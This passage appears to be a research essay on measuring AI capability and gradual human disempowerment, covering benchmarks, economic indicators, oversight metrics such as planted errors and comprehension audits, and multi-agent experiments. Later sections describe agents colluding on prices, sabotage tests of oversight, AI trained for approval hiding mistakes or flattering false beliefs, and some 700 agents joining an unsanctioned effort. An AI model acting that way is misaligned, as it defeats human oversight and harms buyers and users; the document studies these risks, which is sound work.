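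*JobBench* (2026), another workplace test, criticises both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for choosing tasks mainly by their economic value, which makes them tests of whether AI can replace workers. That may be a flaw in a guide to what workers want from AI, but replacement is part of what we want to measure when studying slow failure.

Other tests assess whether an employer would accept the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models earned 65% of the points on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including successors to these, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can earn most of the points for a report that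 is unusable because it omits something essential.

In software, too, work can pass the tests and still be rejected. SWE-bench asks models to fix real problems in public software projects and runs automatic tests on the results. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief article, reports that maintainers, the people who run these projects, rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor quality or violations of the project's conventions. METR likewise says that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of automatic tests. These findings show that a benchmark can isolate the AI's contribution and still overstate its value to the people who receive it. They don't show that half of the code was useless, since a rejected change may need only ten minutes of repair.

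### OpenAI's real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents succeed at its own research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work, meaning the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was therefore at most a few hours in October. This was roughly the same as the horizon for Claude's API requests a year earlier. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

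Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, badly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. The gap in levels is real, but part of it arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a new hire who doesn't know the project. If a newcomer needs three times as long as an experienced OpenAI researcher, a task that takes the researcher three hours counts as nine hours on METR's scale.

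The trend is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026, a Russian news report). Changes in Claude's success rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Fast benchmarks, slow adoption

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Even a general index hides differences between kinds of work, since Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, calculates a rise of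 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

The share of US firms using AI has grown by about 6 percentage points a year. The index has risen by more than twice as many points a year, but this doesn't mean ability is growing more than twice as fast as adoption, because index points aren't percentages. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can be used to rank models but not to measure how much better one is than another, since a small difference in score could reflect a huge difference in ability or almost none.

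Use within OpenAI is more informative because most of the barriers are low there. Its researchers have access to its models, know them well and presumably don't pay for them. At list prices, the median researcher's use of coding agents would have cost $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September, while the share of firms using AI rose by about half a percentage point a month. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore poor evidence of slow progress. Rapid growth in use doesn't prove that progress is rapid either, since agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

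### Would either give a warning in time?

Even an accurate indicator isn't much use if it moves too late. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that we should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks there's a good chance it will come years before world output speeds up.

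Both events would result from new AI abilities, he says, but possibly from different abilities and after different delays. Speeding up the world economy may require AI that is cheaper than people in many jobs, as well as new factories and products. Meanwhile, an AI that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction. AI persuasion tools could also damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer agree on how to govern AI. He cites colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not accelerate much until around 1850.

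Kokotajlo emphasises that the order could be reversed, and the precedent is open to dispute. A commenter on the post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests looking at individual countries, where growth might be visible earlier. Kokotajlo agrees that the output of the most advanced countries is a better metric, but thinks most of his argument still holds. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* also suggests that governments might keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine, so that very strong AI coexists with ordinary growth.

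His argument against waiting for GDP to accelerate is convincing. It is weaker against tracking activity shares in a slow-failure scenario. In that scenario, people lose influence by relying on AI, and their reliance should appear in code, purchases or decisions before it changes total output. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, for example, but its effect on US growth is too small to isolate. If people instead lose influence through persuasion or a political takeover, activity shares might not change, and tests of those abilities would be a better warning.

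*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* proposes measuring the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, that AI could readily automate. This metric avoids the delay because it counts capability even when it is unused. But someone has to judge what AI can do, either by rating tasks or by testing systems, so the metric depends on the evidence we were trying to improve.

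Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the delay is a reason for less alarm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt them and their diffusion through society. Diffusion can require changes to firms, norms and laws, and they argue that it is slow in safety-critical areas. In his slides, Narayanan compares diffusion to the electrification of factories and expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. If that is right, economy-level indicators will rise slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

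Their case for safety rests only partly on slow diffusion. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that the speed of diffusion supports their claims about the labour market, while their argument about misuse depends on making society more resilient. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that diffusion is slow and that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness, but objects to using these points to play down AI's impact.

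Slow diffusion is especially weak reassurance about slow failure, which doesn't depend on AI spreading quickly. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. Whether that takes five years or thirty, the companies end up equally dependent. The extra 25 years would help a great deal if people used them to write laws and keep alternatives to AI in working order, and a rising indicator might prompt them to do so. A national average could still mislead them, because it can stay low while a few important firms or agencies hand over nearly everything to AI.

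### The answer for each ability

Economic indicators capture breadth better than benchmarks of single models, but none of them both covers most work and checks the results. Exposure ratings cover every listed occupation but rely on opinion, and usage records cover only the tasks people bring to AI. Two tests, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, are useful corrections because they include failures that usage records would miss.

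Benchmarks measure reliability better than economy-level indicators do on tasks that take a person up to about a day. For reliability over months, the best evidence is work that stays in use, such as the agent-written code at Anthropic that survived 90 days as often as human-written code. Neither approach has shown the 99% reliability that a long chain of steps may require.

Economic data track coordination better than single-model benchmarks do, mostly because the benchmarks hardly test it. METR's original tasks involve no other agents, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client. Purchases completed by agents are at least some evidence of coordination, though agents make very few.

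Economic data also measure cost advantage better than benchmarks of single models do, if the data include the cost of checking and repair. In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months, which is nearly a direct measure of that advantage. But the choice was hypothetical, and agents that cost $2,400 a day would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days, so their advantage over additional staff is far from obvious.

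Benchmarks are better evidence than economic data of whether AI can operate without human input, because testers leave the agent to work alone, while economic data mostly show what people allow AI to do. But benchmarks don't establish that a system can run unattended for months. METR stresses that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act on its own.

The table rates the evidence from each source on the five abilities.

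| Source of evidence | 1. Breadth | 2. Reliability | 3. Coordination | 4. Cost advantage | 5. No human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational exposure | Fair: covers all listed tasks, but ratings change with the prompt | None: nobody runs the tasks | None: rates one task at a time | Weak: time saved, without prices | None: counts work that a person corrects |
| Usage records | Fair: many occupations, but only tasks people bring | Fair: success rates, but Claude grades itself | None: API requests aren't linked | Weak: estimated time savings | Weak: delegation varies with the product |
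| Code and office work | Weak: mostly software, at a few firms | Good: agent code lasted 90 days as well as human code | Fair: releases rose 30%, far less than commits | Fair: some firms record spending per change | Fair: agents wait for people 80% of the time |
| Purchases, trades and decisions | Weak: narrow programs made half of US share trades | Weak: Michigan kept a system that was mostly wrong | Fair: shops and banks must accept orders | Fair for trading, weak for shopping | Weak: people approve many purchases |
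| GDP and productivity | Weak: AI's effect is too small to isolate | None: errors disappear in the total | Weak: included, but inseparable | Ambiguous: cheaper AI can have a smaller share | None: output is the same whoever approves the work |
| Adoption surveys | Weak: one chatbot counts as much as full automation | None: they don't ask about errors | None: they count firms one by one | Weak: firms may be experimenting | None: they don't ask who decides |
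| Single-model benchmarks | Weak: computing dominates, as Wang and colleagues found | Good up to about 16 hours, at 50% or 80% success | None in METR's original tasks | Weak: agents are faster, but checking has no price | Good for single tasks |
| Tests built from paid work | Fair: 44 occupations in GDPval, 23 of 64 Upwork domains in the Remote Labor Index | Good: people apply a client's standard | None in the Remote Labor Index: no client contact | Fair: compares AI's cost with the freelancer's price | Good for single projects |

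## Does a high AI share mean that people have lost control?

The five abilities describe what AI systems can do, but not who decides what they do. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects figures on AI's growing part in the economy and culture as signs of gradual disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to this kind of inference. If AI writes everyone's code, people may simply be getting more done, and many will be happy about it.

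Suppose AI writes 80% of the code changes at two software firms, Ashby and Brook. Ashby's staff can predict what a change will do, send back the ones they don't want, and undo any change within a day. Brook's staff approve changes without reading them, and they couldn't undo last month's work without breaking this month's. Brook is plausible, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Yet a quarterly statistic on AI-written code would be the same for both firms.

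### Options and understanding

We could ask what each firm would still be able to achieve if it wanted something different. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests trying formal definitions of empowerment, such as the quantity that Alexander Turner and co-authors call POWER. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

POWER(*s*) = the average, over possible goals, of the best result reachable from situation *s*

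Suppose each firm's billing software has four settings, each producing a different result, and the firm is equally likely to want any of the four. The right result is worth 1 and the others 0. Both firms can reach every result, so both have a POWER of 1. But Brook's staff don't know which setting does what. If they choose at random, they get the result they want a quarter of the time, for an average value of 0.25.

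POWER doesn't capture the difference because it is calculated as if people chose perfectly among their options. The post's example is a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons. One commenter adds that a programming language for sound waves can produce any music but doesn't empower people the way a piano does. Calculating POWER also requires a model of every situation the firm could reach, which nobody has for a real company.

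The post also suggests measuring predictability, which Brook lacks. An examiner could give staff 100 unusual invoices and ask what the billing software will do with each. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a similar test for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software, call in the people responsible at short notice, and question them about how it works and how it fails, without letting them use AI to answer. At least one of them would have to know the answer to every important question, and a failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work.

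Auditors could discover a widespread problem without examining everything. If staff would fail on a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if *f* is 25%, and 90 if *f* is 5%. No leading AI company has tried such audits yet, so we don't know how consistently auditors would grade them.

The paper also has some indirect evidence on understanding, from code review in open-source AI projects. People formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use in both early 2024 and 2026. But by June 2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and 46% for the others.

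Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.36 gives 1.02, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. This calculation is rough, and repetitive code may need fewer comments per line, but the result fits the finding that human attention limits what agents produce at Anthropic.

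Understanding isn't enough for control, however. Commuters can predict a train timetable very well without having any say in it.

### Counting overrides

An override rate, the share of AI outputs that people reject or change, looks like a more direct measure of control. But it depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how well people check:

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong outputs that people override, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake.

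Suppose Ashby gives its AI careful instructions, so only 16 of the 800 changes are faulty, and staff reject 12 of them. Brook gives vague instructions, so 120 changes are faulty, and staff reject only the 12 that crash at once. Neither firm rejects any good changes. Both have an override rate of 1.5%, although Ashby catches 75% of its faulty changes and Brook catches 10%.

A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people make the decisions either. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and agents work together, distinguishes overrides that refine the AI's work from those that replace its decision. If a reviewer at an insurer rewrote the explanation of every claim decision but left the decisions unchanged, her override rate would be 100%, even though the AI had decided every claim.

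It also helps to know what people did before they accepted an output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI tools for house hunters, treats it as a warning sign when people accept most outputs but read little of the AI's explanations. This test would identify Brook, but its staff could get around it by opening the explanations and scrolling past them.

### Planting errors

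A firm can measure *h* directly by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends this for finding people who rubber-stamp AI decisions.

Recent experiments suggest that even attentive people miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, experts with these rates would flag 22 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the correct ones. More than four fifths of their objections would be mistaken, which would give a manager a reason to stop listening to them.

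The results also depend on which errors the tester plants. The same experts caught 55% of errors when the AI's rating was off by four points, but 29% when it was off by two. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems as reviewers of ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. A tester who only inserts mistakes would therefore get too favourable a result. Litvak also notes that planted errors may differ from those in real papers.

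People also approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that an AI agent asked permission to take, depending on the permission system. The 67% figure is for participants who had written their own rules in advance. They were asked only about actions that their rules had not settled, so the figure doesn't show that writing rules made them less careful.

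A commenter on the disempowerment post makes the more basic objection that planted errors mostly test whether individual reviewers make expected mistakes, but oversight can also fail because of the institution. A company may ignore a correct warning because it fears legal liability, or respond too slowly. Michigan's unemployment agency had its own reasons to leave its fraud system running, and catching every planted error there wouldn't have helped if nobody acted on the reports.

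One solution is to follow the planted error past the reviewer and record whether the organisation stops it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an experiment with AI-assisted social science, scores its results this way. It counts a flawed study as a contained failure, rather than a failed run, if the person in charge refuses to publish it. A company could do the same, but its managers would behave differently if they knew that the error was a test and would cost nothing to fix.

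### When do people defer to AI?

Reviewers might miss an error because it is hard to see, or because the AI's suggestion leads them to overlook it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that separates these explanations. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

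| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures trust in what people believe is AI, not the effect of a real product in a hospital. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help.

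People who use AI don't always defer to it, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points across 204 court cases and saved them time, so greater reliance on AI improved human oversight there. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a serious mistake by the chatbot.

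*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to reduce deference, such as making people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and auditing a sample of cases where they agreed with it. Both would also help measure deference. If Brook's staff had to write down what a change should do before they saw it, we could count how often they abandoned their own view and how often they were right to do so.

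People can review every item perfectly and still leave the outcome to the AI. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examined 40 analyses that reached opposite conclusions on the same four research questions. For 31 of them, including analyses from both sides of each question, a majority of human reviewers found no major methodological errors. An agent that ran many analyses and submitted only one could therefore choose the conclusion, and its reviewers would be right to approve the work. To keep control, people would have to know which other analyses the agent had run.

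### Oversight inside AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies automate their research and how this affects oversight. It focuses on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. More automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving people better tools and more time. One company with an 80% AI share could therefore have a small gap and another a large one.

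Several of the metrics concern oversight directly:

- Permission lists record which actions AI may take with or without human approval. They are easy to compile, but Brook's list would truthfully say that a person approves every change.
- Time tracking measures how long researchers spend reviewing AI output. Brook's few seconds per change would stand out, though time spent doesn't reveal how hard someone was thinking, and staff may object to the software.
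- A survey after each major decision asks whether people adopted the AI's recommendation without significant changes. They may understate AI's part to protect their reputations.
- Oversight red-teaming instructs an AI to sabotage work in a test environment and counts how often the company's safeguards catch it. It shows what the safeguards can detect, not how often AI attempts sabotage in practice.
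- Retrospectives compare defects in AI output that received different levels of review, and record when someone found them.

Retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap, but a company that stops looking for defects will find fewer of them, so Brook's record could improve as its oversight gets worse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the metric depends on later checks, and they recommend using the metrics together. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* objects that such metrics come with no threshold at which a company must slow down. That is a fair criticism of the metrics as a safety policy, but a company can still learn from a trend without a threshold.

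### What conversations with Claude reveal

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of individual users by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. This definition doesn't depend on how much work AI does. The researchers used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Because they could rarely observe what users valued or did next, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself.

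Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common type, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It appeared in under 1% of those about software, although these made up about 40% of all conversations. AI's share of code would therefore be a poor guide to this kind of disempowerment.

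The low rate for software is partly due to the study's definitions. The study screened out purely technical conversations, and its scale for delegated actions gives the lowest rating when AI helps only with technical tasks. Brook's staff could hand over their entire system to AI and score zero. The study measures whether people lose touch with their own beliefs and values, not whether they can understand or reverse what their company's software does.

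Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown. For example, people may complain less about simple failures as models improve, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

The ratings also show a problem with another measure that the disempowerment post suggests, asking people whether they feel in control. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. Ratings were well below average when users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. Self-report can therefore detect a loss of control that someone has noticed, but people who have accepted a false belief may be very satisfied.

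### Switching the AI off

An outage or a ban tests reliance without asking anyone's opinion. We could define reliance as the share of output that disappears:

reliance = 1 − output without AI ÷ output with AI

If a month without AI cut Ashby's output from 100 units to 40 and Brook's from 100 to 5, Ashby's reliance on AI would be 60% and Brook's 95%, even though their AI shares are equal.

The results depend on the length and scope of the interruption. During a one-day outage, staff at both firms could answer emails and catch up the next day, so measured reliance would be close to zero. If a government banned only one company's model, staff might switch to another, and the test would measure how easily they could do so. An outage that also hit the firms' suppliers and customers would do more damage than either firm's own test had predicted. A firm could get clearer results by switching AI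 off for a month in randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest.

It would also need to repeat the test, because skills fade or never develop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well. But people can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Similarly, a hospital depends on electricity but still decides what to use it for. The danger is greater when people need the lost skill to judge what the AI is doing, or when they can no longer credibly threaten to stop using it.

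### Can people prosper with a smaller share?

Some critics of the gradual-disempowerment argument accept that people's relative influence may shrink but deny that this must be bad for them. They point out that the aristocracy lost power during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. People could own land and businesses, trade with AI systems, and live on the income as pensioners do. Some critics add that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight, so a world in which these systems gain influence could be better overall.

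People could grow wealthier while losing influence. Suppose, for example, that people and autonomous AI systems each own half of all capital. People earn 5% a year, the AI systems earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years, people own 11.5 times as much as they did, but their share of capital has fallen to 9%.

The amount of food or medicine people can get depends on how much they can afford, and they can afford far more. But their access to land and their influence over legislation depend on how much they can spend compared with everyone else. If success in lobbying were proportional to spending, people's chance of getting their way would also fall from 50% to 9%, and they could lose, among other things, the laws that protect their property.

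The critics reply that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, and that the law protects us anyway. But the law protects a pensioner, for example, through courts and police forces staffed by people, in a state that still needs workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need, and the critics would have to explain why the state would then keep enforcing people's rights. The critics are right that an AI share alone does not measure human welfare, so anyone who uses it as a warning should also track people's living standards.

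### Who gains the control that others lose?

Saying that "people have lost control" can also hide that other people have gained it. The AI share is 80% in every row of this table.

| What happens at Brook | Who loses control | Who gains it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner dismisses the staff and directs the AI herself | The staff | The owner |
| Brook can't leave its AI vendor, which changes the software as it likes | The owner and staff | The vendor |
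| Nobody, including the vendor, can predict or stop what the AI does | Everyone | No person |

Only the last row describes a loss of control to AI. The first two describe concentrations of power among people, which could be just as harmful to those who lose out but call for different remedies, such as labour or competition law.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index for the first two cases. It would track the power of groups such as technology companies and civil society, rather than the power of algorithms. They start from definitions such as the political scientist Robert Dahl's, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. They also discuss less visible forms of power, such as keeping a subject off the agenda and shaping what people want.

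Kim and colleagues warn against reducing power to a single number or equating it with money, which is a good reason not to infer power from spending on AI. Their index is still a concept and has no scores yet. They recommend using repeated surveys and discussions with experts and affected groups to decide what the index should include. Even a finished index could miss the case in the last row of the table, because power that no group holds would not appear in any group's score.

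### When good figures are part of the failure

Any of these measures can become less reliable once somebody has a reason to improve the score. In Christiano's scenario, machines get very good at producing the results that people measure, which would include good scores on measures of control. If Brook pays its reviewers for each planted error they catch, they will learn what planted errors look like. Their catch rate could rise from 10% to 90% while they miss as many real faults as before. If a developer trains its AI to win approval, the override rate will fall whether the AI makes fewer mistakes or gets better at making them look right.

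The thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest how this might happen, since an AI trained only to earn them could learn to flatter people's false beliefs. The researchers also tested a preference model, a system that developers use in training to score replies. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, the rate of disempowering replies neither rose nor fell substantially.

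A partial defence is to use checks that people can't easily prepare for. Comprehension audits come at short notice, and the proposal rules out disciplining staff who fail, which gives them less reason to bluff. But a failed audit would still delay a release, so a company would have a strong reason to coach its staff for the next one.

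## Which abilities of AI systems leave no trace in economic data?

Comprehension audits and economic data are both limited because they start from work that AI systems already do where people keep records. AI systems may also have abilities that nobody uses, or that appear only when they interact with other systems. They may depend on human help so routine that nobody records it, or do work that nobody pays for.

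### Unused capability

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

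Economic indicators could not have revealed this model because, like the internal models that METR examined at Anthropic, it had no customers. Theorems have no price, so output statistics would look the same if every proof had failed. Spending on computing may not stand out in the data either. In August, OpenAI had published ten earlier results from an internal version of its model Astra. The company estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is less than the $2,400 worth of coding agents that the median OpenAI researcher used per day in October.

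The October model's ability is harder to judge. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The number of families is 9% of the number of problems, and the number of manuscripts is 18%, but neither figure is a success rate, because a family can contain several proofs of one result and might also settle more than one problem. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI warns that some of the proofs without one could contain errors, and nobody had independently verified the collection when it came out.

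OpenAI published results from unreleased models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts in February at ten research-level problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős while evaluating an unreleased model, and shared it in May.

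Aggregate competence covers only deployed systems, so a withheld model adds nothing to it. But the model can add a great deal on the day its developer releases it, as OpenAI has since done with Astra. The change would appear in economic data only after customers had started to use the model.

Regular reports on internal use could close some of this gap by recording when a company first used a model, for what work, with how much computing, and how often the model failed. OpenAI's October release includes estimates of computing and the number of problems attempted. An independent panel that OpenAI set up to advise AI companies had urged them to publish mathematical results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing used, Business Standard reports.

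Mathematics is an unusually easy case, though, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. They could not check a model's help with planning a company's strategy in the same way. And as long as the reports are voluntary, a company can leave out anything it wants to keep private.

Reports from AI companies would also miss unused capability among their customers. *The Organizational AI Gap*, an article in One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI at work, relays executives' accounts of teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive. The rest of the company often struggles to keep up. These are anecdotes without measured output, but even if 30 of a company's 10,000 employees became 30 times as productive, its average productivity would rise by less than 9%, and its answer to a survey on whether it uses AI would not change.

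### When does a team of agents beat one?

Testing one agent doesn't reveal what many can do together. The best evidence on this comes from controlled experiments, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several.

In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and they shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million, or about three per million.

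Much of the team's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than using either one. The team's success also depended on the model, since a team running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

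Teams of AI agents that had to pool their information did worse than a single agent that had all of it. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and the full set favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. In 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

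A company that tested its agents on complete files would greatly overestimate how well they would do as a group with the same facts divided among them. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same weakness, so an AI team that does worse than a single agent may still do as well as the human committee it replaces.

Agents also struggled when their work depended on one another's. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. In the 80-agent groups, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. All the games were bad, and telling the agents to follow a chief executive made little difference.

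The Opus 4.8 team would have scored highly on a measure of merged code, although its members barely cooperated and their product was poor. The experiment had no single-agent comparison, so it can't show that one agent would have done better. An informal Minecraft test, in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation, also lacked this comparison. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing someone to handle a single piece of fertiliser.

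Counts of activity can be even more misleading. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic attributes such failures partly to the agents' similarity, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

AI agents sometimes cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched one another's prices to the penny without communicating directly, by reading the public listings. In sales data from a real market, these agents could look like very good sellers.

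In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test had communicated with one another, and that some 700 had joined one unsanctioned effort. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that they organised themselves into teams without prompting. No one could have predicted this ability from data on purchases, output or adoption. The article also reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages, so we should expect the ability to improve.

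To track how well AI agents work together, testers could give the same task to one agent and to a team, with the same total information and number of tokens, and publish the ratio of their results. They would need to repeat the test with teams that mix agents from different companies, because the agents that meet in real markets won't all run the same model.

### Project Swap

Anthropic has also tested agents that represent people with different interests. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Each participant's agent then pitched the book to other people's agents and haggled with them on an open trading floor. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 people took part.

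Participants also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood people's preferences. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs (about 27 of 45), compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but it is a weak basis for making choices on someone's behalf. It also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

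Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. It told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help make sure everyone got a book. Clubic reports that ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, while agents running Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running the smaller model Haiku. The score was based on Claude's ranking of the books, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the person would have preferred the book.

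In an earlier experiment with real money, in December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*. When agents running the two models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more on average, or about 17% of the average deal. Yet people rated the fairness of their deals almost the same with either model, at 4.05 and 4.06 out of 7.

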